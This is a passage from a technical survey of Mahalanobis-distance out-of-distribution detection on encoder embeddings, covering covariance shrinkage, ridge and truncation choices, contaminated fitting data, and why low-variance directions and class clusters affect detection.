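The matrix in brackets is the covariance with a ridge of $\lambda = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}m$. The factor in front multiplies every score by the same constant, so shrinkage and this ridge rank inputs identically. Even a small $\rho$ can greatly increase low variances. In the two-dimensional example, where $m$ is 2.02, shrinking by $\rho = 0.1$ changes the variances from 4 and 0.04 to 3.80 and 0.24, and both points then score 4.2.

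Ledoit and Wolf's method, published in 2004, computes $\rho$ from the ID embeddings alone. It aims to minimise the expected sum of squared errors in the entries of the covariance:

$$\rho = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \|(z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top - \Sigma\|^2}{\|\Sigma - mI\|^2}\right)$$

Here $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator estimates the sampling noise and shrinks as $N$ grows. The denominator measures how far the covariance is from a multiple of the identity. For example, if Gaussian embeddings spread their variance evenly over 50 of 768 directions, $\rho$ is about 0.03 with 2,000 embeddings and 0.001 with 50,000.

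With plentiful data, then, the correction is slight. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2021), in *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied it to a label-free Mahalanobis detector on frozen image features and found that it had "limited impact" on performance. With very few embeddings it can matter much more. Talur and colleagues compared four treatments of the covariance on their fine-tuned RoBERTa, repeating each experiment 20 times. The pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions with zero variance, is their baseline, and the diagonal estimate ignores all correlations. The average AUROCs were:

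| Dataset | Fitting embeddings | Pseudo-inverse | Diagonal | $\rho = 0.1$ | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 intents | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| ROSTD, all intents | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.960 |

The choice of $\rho$ made little difference, and by the time there were 1,500 embeddings, shrinkage no longer helped. These detectors used intent labels and an encoder trained on the task, so the results may not hold for a single Gaussian fitted to embeddings from a frozen encoder.

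Ledoit and Wolf's criterion is also a poor match for detection. Estimating a variance of 0.04 as 0.01 adds only 0.0009 to the squared error but multiplies that direction's weight by four. Estimating a variance of 4 as 4.4 adds 0.16 but lowers the weight by only 9%. Other work uses criteria closer to the task. *High-Dimensional Covariance Shrinkage for Signal Detection* (2021) proves that, among a broad class of shrinkage estimators, a later nonlinear Ledoit–Wolf estimator, which adjusts each eigenvalue separately, is asymptotically optimal for detecting signals. *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's $T^2$ in High Dimensions* (2025) develops shrinkage for a test statistic closely related to the Mahalanobis score, and is meant to tolerate non-Gaussian data.

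### Discarding directions instead

The pseudo-inverse inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and gives the remaining directions a weight of zero. Truncation goes further and keeps only the leading directions, those with the most variance. Suppose the example has a third coordinate that never varies in the ID data. The weights on a squared deviation are then:

| Method | Variance 4 | Variance 0.04 | Variance 0 |
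|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse | 0.25 | 25 | 0 |
| Truncation to one direction | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.25 | 20 | 100 |
| Shrinkage, $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.27 | 5.9 | 7.4 |

The pseudo-inverse gives the third coordinate zero weight, while the ridge gives it the largest weight. Shrinking the ridge widens this gap, so the pseudo-inverse isn't the limit as the ridge goes to zero. In practice, the pseudo-inverse needs a cut-off below which eigenvalues count as zero. A slight change in an eigenvalue near the cut-off can switch a direction's weight between very large and zero.

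Which treatment is better depends on why the variance is zero. Doorenbos and colleagues regard directions in which the ID data hardly vary as invariants of that data. An input that breaks an invariant is suspicious, and the pseudo-inverse would ignore the violation. But the variance may be zero only because $N$ is small. With 60 embeddings in 768 dimensions, at least 709 directions have no variance in the sample, and new ID inputs deviate in them too. A small ridge then makes these directions dominate the score, which ranks inputs almost entirely by their distance from the subspace that the fitting embeddings span. That can still be a reasonable detector. *Efficient Anomaly Detection via Matrix Sketching* uses distance from the leading subspace because this distance is less sensitive to tiny variances than the Mahalanobis sum over the other directions.

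The evidence on truncation is mixed. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) tested it on three frozen CLIP-type encoders, using distances to class means. They kept the leading directions that hold 95% or 99% of the variance, depending on how quickly the eigenvalues fall. Across near- and far-OOD averages on four ID datasets, truncation beat both the full inverse and Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 cases. The gains were below 0.01 AUROC on CIFAR-10 but larger on ImageNet, where far-OOD AUROC for the MetaCLIP2 encoder rose from 0.828 to 0.906. Sampling noise can't explain that gain because ImageNet has more than a million training images, so the discarded directions must themselves have been unhelpful.

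Rippel and colleagues found the opposite with product defects, where dropping the directions that hold the last 1% of the variance lowered AUROC from 0.967 to 0.934. The two studies differ in their encoders, use of class labels and kind of OOD input. Truncation therefore seems unsafe as a default when there are no OOD examples to test it on.

### Choosing the ridge from ID data

One way to choose $\lambda$ without OOD data is to set aside part of the ID data, fit the mean and covariance on the rest, and pick the $\lambda$ that gives the held-out embeddings the highest average log-density. If $v_i$ is their average squared deviation in direction $i$, this means minimising

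$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\frac{v_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda} + \log(\lambda_i+\lambda)\right]$$

The logarithm is needed because the first term alone always shrinks as the ridge grows. For a single direction, the sum is smallest when $\lambda_i + \lambda = v_i$. If the estimated variance is 0.14 and held-out inputs have a variance of 1, the best ridge for that direction is 0.86. For directions with overestimated variance, the best ridge is zero, so a single ridge for all directions is a compromise. One eigendecomposition is enough to try any number of ridge values.

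Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) write in *COMBOOD* that the ridge cannot be learned through cross-validation. This is true if the aim is the best detection, because measuring detection requires OOD inputs that nobody has yet. The ridge that best describes the ID data can be chosen by held-out likelihood, but it may not be the best one for detection.

Suppose one direction has variance 100, the other 767 have variance 0.01, and the data are Gaussian and so plentiful that the estimates are nearly exact. Held-out likelihood then picks a ridge close to zero. Consider two kinds of OOD input:

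- An input that is five standard deviations out in the first direction and otherwise ordinary gains about 25 points. Without a ridge, ID scores have a standard deviation of 39, so it barely stands out. At $\lambda = 1$ the gain is still about 25, but the standard deviation of ID scores falls to 1.5, so the input is easy to detect.
- An input that varies twice as much as ID data in the other 767 directions stands out by almost 20 standard deviations without a ridge, by about five at $\lambda = 1$ and by only 0.1 at $\lambda = 100$.

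Known OOD examples could be used to choose the ridge value, but only for detecting inputs like them. In *Adaptable High-Dimensional Change Point Detection via Ridge Regularization*, Li and Xu (2026) study a related problem, detecting when the mean of a sequence changes. They compute the test statistic for several ridge values and take the maximum, which avoids relying on a single value.

Rajasekaran and colleagues did publish a sweep from no ridge to pure Euclidean distance, and found that $\lambda = 1$ worked well for all their networks and datasets. They scaled each feature to variance 1, so this ridge equals the average variance and corresponds to a shrinkage of $\rho = 0.5$, far stronger than the small constants above. However, their features were the lowest and highest values entering each activation layer of a classifier, and they compared the ridges on the test sets. Copying the value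 to the embeddings of a frozen encoder would therefore be risky.

### Contaminated fitting data

A ridge doesn't help if some of the fitting data are OOD. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the bank's logged messages are about food, and their average embedding lies a distance $\delta$ from that of the genuine banking messages. The food messages pull the mean towards themselves, leaving their own average $(1-\varepsilon)\delta$ away from it. They also add a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2$ in that direction. Their offset can therefore raise their average score by at most

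$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2\delta^2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2} = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

however large $\delta$ is. If 2% of the messages are about food, the limit is 49, not much more than one standard deviation of Gaussian ID scores for $d = 768$. With a clean fit, an offset of 20 standard deviations would add 400. Unusual but genuine ID inputs can have a similar effect. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) illustrates how outlying ID embeddings can stretch the covariance towards OOD inputs and reduce their distance.

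Robust estimators limit the influence of such points. The best known is the minimum covariance determinant, which searches for a subset of the data, often about half, whose covariance has the smallest determinant. It then estimates the mean and covariance mainly from that subset. The subset must contain more than $d$ points, which is a serious drawback in high dimensions. For example, half of 1,500 embeddings is too few for $d = 768$. Maciejewski and colleagues tried the method on clean Gaussian data with 5,000 points, and it inflated the distances of new ID points even more than the ordinary covariance did. They concluded that it is unsuitable for high-dimensional data. *Anomaly detection using data depth* (2022) also describes robust covariance estimation as difficult and computationally demanding when $d$ is large.

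Combining robustness with shrinkage looks more promising. *Robust Shrinkage Estimation of High-dimensional Covariance Matrices* (2010) tests such an estimator on intrusion detection with a wireless sensor network, using 200 measurements in 182 dimensions. The combined estimator detected intrusions best, followed by Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a robust estimator without shrinkage, and the ordinary covariance. The data were heavy-tailed radio signals, so the ranking might differ on embeddings.

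A simpler remedy is to fit the Gaussian, have a person check the highest-scoring inputs, remove those that are OOD and fit again. The check matters because rare ID inputs also score high. Doorenbos and colleagues give the example of the Norwegian Lundehund, a rare dog breed that would probably lie in a sparse region of a dog photo dataset but is still ID. Automatically removing the top few percent would train the detector to flag this breed.

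## Why directions of small variance carry much of the signal

A ridge reduces the weight of the directions in which ID data vary least, which weakens detection to the extent that those directions help separate OOD from ID data. One hypothesis is that they help a great deal, because OOD embeddings vary along many directions in which ID embeddings hardly do, and dividing by the small ID variance magnifies the difference.

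To state this precisely, compare the average squared deviation of OOD embeddings from the ID mean with the ID variance in the same direction:

$$r_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[y_i^2]}{\lambda_i}$$

For ID embeddings this ratio is 1, so without a ridge the average OOD score exceeds the average ID score by $\sum_i (r_i - 1)$.

The hypothesis is that $r_i$ tends to be larger where $\lambda_i$ is small. This would happen, for example, if whatever makes an input unusual added about the same variance to every direction. Adding 0.04 to variances of 4 and 0.04 gives ratios of 1.01 and 2. If OOD deviations were instead larger than ID ones by the same factor in every direction, $r_i$ would be the same everywhere, and low-variance directions would carry no more signal than the others.

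Low-variance directions may also detect better as a group than the leading ones simply because there are many more of them. Suppose $r_i = 1.2$ in all 512 directions of a Gaussian embedding. The nine leading directions together raise the average OOD score by 1.8, which is less than half the standard deviation of their contribution to ID scores. The other 503 raise it by 101, which is 3.2 times the corresponding standard deviation.

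### Splitting the distance

In 2020, Kamoi and Kobayashi tested the hypothesis on a ResNet, a convolutional image classifier, which they trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD inputs were the house-number photographs of the SVHN dataset. They sorted the 512 eigenvectors by variance and summed $y_i^2/\lambda_i$ over only some of them. They did this for the global score and for the class-conditional score, which measures distance to the nearest class mean:

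| Directions used | AUROC, global | AUROC, class-conditional |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 0.9392 | 0.9392 |
| 10 to 512 | 0.9394 | 0.9405 |
| 1 to 9 | not reported | 0.8809 |

Dropping the nine leading directions, which hold about 70% of the variance, did not worsen out-of-distribution detection. Yet a simple classifier using only those nine classified 94.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, as many as with all 512. Using directions 10 to 512, it classified 20.5% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Nine is a natural cutoff because the means of ten classes span at most nine dimensions, although Kamoi and Kobayashi call it arbitrary.

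The class-conditional score was derived from the way a classifier assigns probabilities, which suggested that it measured the classifier's confidence. If Mahalanobis distance instead mostly uses information that the classifier ignores, adding a confidence score should improve detection. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this with ODIN, a detector based on classifier confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, with SVHN as the OOD data, AUROC was 0.938 for ODIN, 0.974 for the global Mahalanobis score and 0.990 for the combination. These versions drew on several layers and used OOD examples for tuning. The combination usually also helped on kinds of OOD data not used in tuning, but for one CIFAR-100 network it lowered AUROC from 0.851 to 0.700.

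The split-distance experiment is limited evidence about frozen encoders, because SVHN looks very different from CIFAR-10 and the encoder was trained with the ID labels. Training with labels can itself create directions of small variance, since it pulls each class together and leaves little variation outside the directions that separate the classes.

*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) provides evidence from text that directions of small variance carry much of the signal. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the 150 intents of CLINC150. The ID requests then lay close to their class means, so about 150 dimensions could approximately describe them. In the remaining directions, where variance was small, the terms of the Mahalanobis sum were clearly larger for OOD requests. RoBERTa without fine-tuning didn't show this pattern.

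### Product defects on a frozen encoder

The study of product defects by Rippel and colleagues, also from 2020, is closer to the label-free method because its encoder, an EfficientNet-B4 classifier trained on ImageNet, was frozen. The team used photographs from the MVTec AD dataset and fitted one Gaussian per product category, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, at each of nine levels of the network. The full Mahalanobis distance did best at level 7, which has 272 dimensions, and far outperformed Euclidean distance there.

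They then refitted the Gaussian after keeping only the leading or only the trailing directions:

| Directions kept at level 7 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.967 |
| Leading, 99% of the variance | 0.934 |
| Leading, 95% of the variance | 0.871 |
| Trailing, 1% of the variance | 0.961 |
| Trailing, 0.1% of the variance | 0.945 |
| Trailing, 0.01% of the variance | 0.896 |

The trailing directions with 1% of the variance did almost as well as the whole embedding. The number of directions can't fully explain this, because the last row uses only about 16 of the 272 on average. The pattern also held at the other levels. Dropping the last 1% of the variance lowered AUROC at all nine, while keeping only that 1% never lowered it by more than 0.01.

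A plausible reason is that ImageNet training makes the network respond to many shapes, colours and textures, few of which vary among photographs of intact screws. A scratch or a broken tip then changes features that are nearly constant across intact screws. Rippel and colleagues add that a network trained only on defect-free photographs would have little opportunity to learn such features. Their autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, was trained that way and reached 0.818 at best, while the Mahalanobis distance summed over all levels reached 0.952. The two detectors differ in more than their training data, so the comparison is only weak evidence for their argument.

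In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) measured a ratio much like $r_i$ on a frozen Vision Transformer. Their ID data were microscope images of tumour tissue, and their OOD data were images of breast cells prepared differently. They trained a small autoencoder on the ID embeddings and analysed the residual, the part of each embedding that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Fewer than a third of the directions held over 90% of the residual variance. The ratio of OOD to ID squared deviations was on average 1.64 times as high in the remaining directions as in these.

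This agrees with the hypothesis, although residuals may behave differently from the embeddings themselves. The breast cells are also an easy example. On the far-OOD sets, which include them, the plain Euclidean length of the residual already had an AUROC of 0.999, so weighting by inverse variance could hardly improve it. On the near-OOD sets, the weighting raised AUROC from 0.778 to 0.834.

### When the leading directions matter more

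In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) describe a case in which the low-variance directions make detection harder. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, used CIFAR-10 as OOD and computed the class-conditional score. OOD images deviated more than ID images in the 120 directions with the most variance, but the two groups had similar average deviations in all the others.

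With every direction included, AUROC was 0.750. It peaked at 0.797 with the 76 leading directions, though this number was chosen by searching on the test data. Removing the leading directions made detection worse. The global score, which Kamoi and Kobayashi found very effective on SVHN, had an AUROC of 0.529 on this pair.

A simulation in the same paper shows how directions without signal weaken detection. Two ID classes have means of −1 and 1 in the first of 1,024 dimensions, and OOD points are centred on −3 and 3. The standard deviation is 0.25 in every dimension, and the other 1,023 dimensions have the same distribution for ID and OOD. The first dimension alone separates ID from OOD almost perfectly, since OOD points lie about eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean. That distance adds 64 to the average OOD score. But random variation over all 1,024 dimensions gives ID scores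 a standard deviation of 45, so ID and OOD scores overlap heavily and AUROC is only 0.831.

The tail can detect near-OOD inputs as well as far-OOD ones. For example, it detected scratched screws, which look very much like intact ones. Whether the tail or the leading directions detect an OOD input may depend more on whether the input differs in ways in which the ID data already vary. CIFAR-100 contains 100 kinds of object, so the properties that distinguish one kind from another have high variance, and a new kind of object mostly differs in the same properties. Intact screws all have unbroken tips, so a broken tip probably changes the embedding in directions where the ID data vary little.

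### Modern encoders differ

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, repeated this kind of analysis on recent image encoders with ImageNet as the ID data. They measured the separation in each direction as the average OOD value of $y_i^2/\lambda_i$ minus the average ID value. They also recomputed the false positive rate using only the first $K$ directions, and only the last $K$, for different values of $K$. They did this for the global score and the class-based ones.

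Some of the encoders came close to their best error rate with a few leading directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. A ViT trained on ImageNet-21K did best when the score used mainly the trailing directions. This variation is consistent with Bolluyt and Comaniciu's success with truncation on CLIP-type encoders and with truncation's failure on product defects.

The result for the ImageNet-21K ViT doesn't mean that its directions of small variance make a strong detector. With all directions included, the model's class-conditional score had an FPR95 of 64.1% on NINCO, a near-OOD set, among the worst of the 22 encoders. The same architecture had an FPR95 of 40.5% after further training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If a detector improves when it ignores the leading directions, part of the reason may be that those directions were hurting it.

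Large separation in single directions also didn't guarantee a low error rate. Janiak and colleagues tested two versions of the image encoder BEiTv2, one fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the other on ImageNet-21K. The first had stronger separation in many directions, but its overall performance was no better or even worse. On NINCO, its FPR95 was 50.6%, compared with 47.5% for the second.

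The separations add up to the difference between the average OOD and ID scores, but the error rate also depends on how widely the scores spread. If the 768 terms of a Gaussian score vary independently, ID scores have a standard deviation of 39, and a difference of 100 is 2.6 standard deviations. If a common factor also multiplies all of an input's terms, and varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 20%, the standard deviation of ID scores rises to about 159, and the same difference is only 0.6 standard deviations. Embedding length could be such a factor, and *Mahalanobis++* identifies it as a strong confounder in Mahalanobis detection.

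### The most useful directions can be the worst estimated

If the hypothesis holds, the detector relies most on the directions whose variances it estimates least reliably. It chooses its directions using the same embeddings from which it estimates their variances, so the smallest variances come out too small. For Gaussian data and a direction chosen in advance, the typical relative error is $\sqrt{2/N}$, or about 3% with 2,000 embeddings, whether the variance is 4 or 0.04. As expected from this underestimation of the smallest variances, fitting only the trailing directions raised the false alarm rate in the defect study.

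This may be one reason why a larger encoder doesn't always help. Di Salvo and colleagues found that the *Mahalanobis++* detector generally did worse with base-size encoders than with small ones, which have half the dimension (384 instead of 768). They suspect that the covariance estimates were unreliable. One of their two ID sets had only 1,535 photographs of skin lesions. With that many images, a shift of the OOD inputs would keep roughly 87% of its size in standard deviations at 384 dimensions and 71% at 768, according to the factor $\sqrt{1-d/N}$ from the discussion of sampling error.

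A ridge reduces these errors, and a moderate one need not destroy the signal in the tail. Suppose 20 directions have variance 1, the other 748 have variance 0.001, and OOD embeddings differ only in having 1.3 times the ID variance in those 748. For Gaussian data with a known covariance, the average OOD score then exceeds the ID average by:

| Ridge | Difference in ID standard deviations |
|---|---|
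| 0 | 5.7 |
| 0.001 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 |

A ridge equal to the tail's variance barely weakens detection here, because it halves all 748 weights together and the tail still contributes most of the score. It also reduces the effect of errors in the estimated variances. If the sample variance in one of these directions is 0.00014 instead of 0.001, its weight is about seven times too high without a ridge, but only 1.75 times too high with a ridge of 0.001. With a much larger ridge, random variation in the 20 leading directions hides the signal.

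A large ridge would probably help with Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier, because it would suppress directions that add only noise. The same ridge could remove much of the signal for the product defects.

### OOD data that vary less than ID data

Under the hypothesis, OOD embeddings deviate more than ID embeddings in the tail. If they deviate less, $r_i$ is below 1, and dividing by the small variances magnifies a difference that lowers the OOD score. With $r_i = 0.8$ in the 748 tail directions of the last example, and no ridge, the average OOD score would be 150 points below the ID average, almost four standard deviations. A detector that flags only high scores would accept nearly all of these inputs.

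Little variation among the OOD inputs isn't enough to cause this failure. If OOD embeddings have variance $v_i$ around their own mean, and that mean lies $\delta_i$ from the ID mean, then

$$r_i = \frac{v_i + \delta_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

If the ID variance is 0.04 and the OOD variance is 0.01, $r_i$ is 0.25 when the means coincide and 2.5 when they are 0.3 apart. A very uniform set of OOD inputs can therefore still score high if its mean is far enough from the ID mean.

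House numbers are a natural test because their content is less varied than CIFAR-10's. Barkley and colleagues report near-perfect AUROCs for this pair on DINOv3, which means that the OOD embeddings lie farther out overall, but the AUROCs aren't enough to determine which directions are responsible or whether some have ratios below 1.

In the defect study, the leading directions at level 1, the earliest stage of the network, held 95% of the variance but had an AUROC of only 0.458. This would mean that defective products tend to lie slightly closer to the mean than intact ones, but the standard error is 0.054, so it could be chance. The trailing directions at the same level held 0.01% of the variance and reached an AUROC of 0.699, so defective products tended to lie farther from the mean in those directions.

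Ren and colleagues also report a failure on DNA sequences. They used a language model pretrained on such sequences and treated bacteria absent from the ID data as OOD. The class-conditional score had an AUROC of 0.485. The ratios may all have been close to 1, or ratios above and below 1 may have cancelled out. We can't tell which from the overall AUROC.

Janiak and colleagues measure the relative change in each eigenvalue from the ID training data to new data, with negative values meaning that the new data are more compressed. This tests the hypothesis only indirectly, because it compares the $i$-th largest variance in one dataset with the $i$-th largest in the other, and these may belong to different directions. It also measures variance around the new data's own mean, so it leaves out $\delta_i$. A direct test would select OOD data that vary little and measure their deviations from the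 ID mean along the ID eigenvectors. None of these studies does that, so the hypothesis remains untested on the inputs most likely to contradict it.

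## What a single Gaussian assumes, and when clustered data break it

A single Gaussian reduces all the ID embeddings to one mean and one covariance, although the inputs may show ten kinds of object or express 150 kinds of request. The method relies on five assumptions:

- The ID embeddings have one centre. Distance from the mean then measures how unusual an input is. If the embeddings form separate groups, the mean may lie in an empty region between them.
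- Embeddings that are equally common lie on an ellipsoid. The covariance then describes the whole shape of the data.
- The tails are light, so very distant ID embeddings are rare. ID scores then stay in a narrow band around $d$, and a moderate OOD deviation stands out.
- The fitting data contain only ID inputs. Otherwise the ellipsoid stretches towards the inputs that the detector should flag.
- The encoder gives OOD inputs different embeddings from ID inputs. Without this, no distance can help.

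Real embeddings often violate a Gaussian's assumptions about shape. Kamoi and Kobayashi trained a digit classifier with two final features and found that the classes stretched outwards like spokes, because such a classifier mostly compares directions. Ellipses fit these classes poorly. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, note that even the embeddings of one class may not be Gaussian unless training constrains them, and they use distances to nearest neighbours instead. *Mahalanobis++* treats large differences in embedding length as a sign of severe violations.

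### Ranking needs less than density

A detector only has to score most OOD inputs higher than most ID inputs, so it can work even when the Gaussian estimates their density poorly. Suppose the ID embeddings follow a multivariate Student's t distribution, which has the same ellipsoidal density contours as a Gaussian but much heavier tails. The fitted Gaussian then greatly underestimates how often ID embeddings lie far from the mean. But ranking inputs by increasing $S$ still gives the same order as ranking them by decreasing true density, because both depend only on which ellipsoid an input lies on. The error in the tails matters when someone uses the chi-squared law to set a threshold.

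Even the true ID density doesn't always give the best ranking. The best ranking sorts inputs by the ratio of OOD density to ID density, but the OOD density is unknown in advance. Ranking by low ID density is optimal if the OOD density is flat over the region in question, which is a strong assumption about inputs nobody has collected.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-dimensional example to show that a worse fit to the ID data can improve AUROC on a particular test set. ID data have mean 0, OOD data have mean 2, and both have variance 1. A Gaussian centred at 0 fits the ID data perfectly and gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving its centre towards minus infinity ruins the fit but raises the AUROC to 0.921, because the detector then flags large values. If the OOD mean were −2 instead, the misplaced Gaussian would give an AUROC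 of only 0.079, while the correct one would still give 0.855. A good fit is therefore still useful when OOD inputs could lie on any side of the ID data.

The same conflict appeared on real features. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per ImageNet class to ResNet-50 features, then gradually replaced the covariance with the identity matrix. As they did so, the fit to the in-distribution data got worse, but out-of-distribution detection steadily improved.

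A larger encoder may improve detection without making the embeddings more Gaussian. When Barkley and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, the ID scores spread out more as the DINOv3 model grew, but the OOD scores moved far enough outward that detection still improved. Some of this broadening would occur even with perfectly Gaussian embeddings, whose scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, which rises from 28 for the small model's 384 dimensions to 45 for the large model's 1,024.

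### Variation within and between classes

Class labels help explain what the single Gaussian does to clustered data. Suppose class $k$ has $n_k$ inputs with mean $\mu_k$. The deviation of an embedding from the global mean has two parts:

$$z_i - \mu = (z_i - \mu_k) + (\mu_k - \mu)$$

The covariance averages the products of these deviations. The cross terms cancel because deviations from a class's own mean sum to zero, which leaves

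$$\Sigma = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k\sum_{i \in k}(z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^\top}_{S_w} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top}_{S_b}$$

*NECO* (2023), a paper on detection with trained classifiers, uses the same decomposition. $S_w$ is the within-class covariance, such as the variation among cats, and $S_b$ is the between-class covariance, such as the difference between cats and trucks. The single Gaussian's covariance includes both, so in directions where the class means are far apart, the total variance is large and deviations add little to the distance. When Janiak and colleagues compared many image encoders, the global score's error rate correlated mainly with the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ and $S_b$.

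### A new class between two known ones

Suppose the ID data consist of two equally large classes with means at $+a$ and $-a$ on the first axis. Within each class, the coordinates are independent and have variance 1. The global mean is then 0, and the global variance is $1 + a^2$ on the first axis and 1 on the others. The average ID score is $d$.

Now a new class appears with its mean at 0, halfway between the two known ones, and the same variance of 1 in every direction. Its expected score is

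$$\mathbb{E}[S] = d - 1 + \frac{1}{1+a^2}$$

This is below the ID average for any nonzero $a$. With $a = 5$ and $d = 768$, the new class scores 767.04 on average and the ID data score 768. The new class is five standard deviations from each known class, and the first coordinate alone would identify nearly all of its members, but the global score ranks them as slightly more typical than ID inputs.

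More classes can make this worse. Suppose 100 class means spread over 99 directions, with between-class variance nine times the within-class variance in each direction. A new class at the centre would score 89 points below the ID average, or more than two standard deviations. The AUROC would be about 0.05, so the detector would accept almost all of the new class.

OOD inputs sometimes land between known classes. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to sort newsgroup posts into topics and found that OOD texts landed between the most similar topics. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) reports a related pattern in image classifiers, where ID clusters tend to lie farther from the origin than OOD features. Both studies used encoders that had learned to separate the ID classes.

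A frozen encoder has had no such training, so its gaps between classes may be much smaller. In RoBERTa before fine-tuning, Uppaal and colleagues found an average angle of 1.5° between the means of the newsgroup topics and 4.3° between a post and its own topic's mean, so the embeddings formed essentially one cluster. After fine-tuning, these angles were 91° and 20°. The single cluster before fine-tuning supports using a single Gaussian on a frozen encoder, but not conclusively, because angles mostly reflect the directions with the most variance, while the Mahalanobis score gives all directions equal weight.

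### A new class in an unused direction

Suppose the new class instead differs from a known class by $b$ units along the second axis, where the known classes have the same mean. Its expected score rises by $b^2$. The ID scores have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2d}$, so the new class has to be quite far away before it stands out:

| Dimension | Standard deviation of ID scores | $b$ that raises the average score by one standard deviation |
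|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 384 | 28 | 5.3 |
| 768 | 39 | 6.3 |
| 2,560 | 72 | 8.5 |

With 768 dimensions and $b = 6.3$, the second coordinate alone would separate the new class from the ID data almost perfectly, but the full score has an AUROC of only about 0.75 because the other 767 directions add only random variation. This is the dilution problem that Ren and colleagues simulated, and it remains even when the classes are known. In the midpoint example with $a = 5$, using distance to the nearest class mean would raise the new class's average score by only 17 points, less than half a standard deviation.

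Many small deviations can have the same effect as one large one: a shift of 0.23 standard deviations in each of the 768 directions also raises the average score by about 39. The global score is therefore well suited to inputs that are slightly unusual in many respects, but poorly suited to inputs that are very unusual in only one or two, as near-OOD inputs probably often are. A photograph of an unfamiliar bird has similar background, lighting and texture to photographs of familiar birds, while a photograph of a house number differs from them in almost every respect.

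Li and colleagues measured how much irrelevant directions hurt a class-conditional Mahalanobis detector on four ImageNet classifiers. They computed principal components from the ID and OOD features together and kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but the selection required OOD data and didn't transfer. For a small ViT, the 32 components that helped detect ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from categories outside ImageNet's 1,000, made detection of textures and nature photographs significantly worse. Irrelevant directions therefore seem to cause a large part of the error on these encoders, but removing them requires knowing what kind of OOD input to expect.

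### Why clusters often do little harm

The differences between the means of $K$ classes span at most $K-1$ dimensions, so $S_b$ has at most $K-1$ nonzero eigenvalues. If all classes have the same within-class covariance, we can whiten the embeddings so that $S_w$ becomes the identity, without changing any score. The global covariance is then $I + S_b$. In every direction perpendicular to the differences between class means, all classes have the same centre and a variance of 1, so the ID data look like a single cluster there, however far apart the classes are in other directions.

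| ID data | Classes | Dimension | Directions that clusters can alter | Directions left unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 768 | 9 | 759 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 768 | 99 | 669 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 2,560 | 149 | 2,411 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 768 | up to 768 | possibly none |

This may explain why Kamoi and Kobayashi found the same AUROC for the global and class-conditional scores with CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD. Other studies found that one cluster can be enough. *SSD* (2021), a detector for encoders trained without labels, did best with a single cluster on features from the network's last block, with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, though more clusters helped in the three earlier blocks. *Is it all a cluster game?* (2022) found that a single cluster was competitive on all its datasets and particularly suited SimCLR, another encoder trained without labels.

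A single Gaussian can fall much further behind class-conditional Gaussians when there are more classes. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, Ren and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.838 for the global score and 0.885 for the class-conditional one, a gap of about 0.05. Swapping the datasets raises the number of ID classes from 10 to 100 and widens the gap to 0.22. This is consistent with the rank argument, though the two tests also differ in their OOD images.

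The rank argument can't explain the whole loss, since 100 classes still leave most directions unaffected. Those directions help detect OOD inputs only if the inputs deviate in them, and a new kind of object may deviate mostly in the directions that separate the known classes.

The number of labels is also only a rough guide to the number of clusters. ImageNet includes many similar dog breeds, so its 1,000 class means may differ noticeably in far fewer than 768 directions. A single class can also contain several clusters, such as cats photographed indoors and outdoors. Even a few classes with different covariances violate the argument's assumption.

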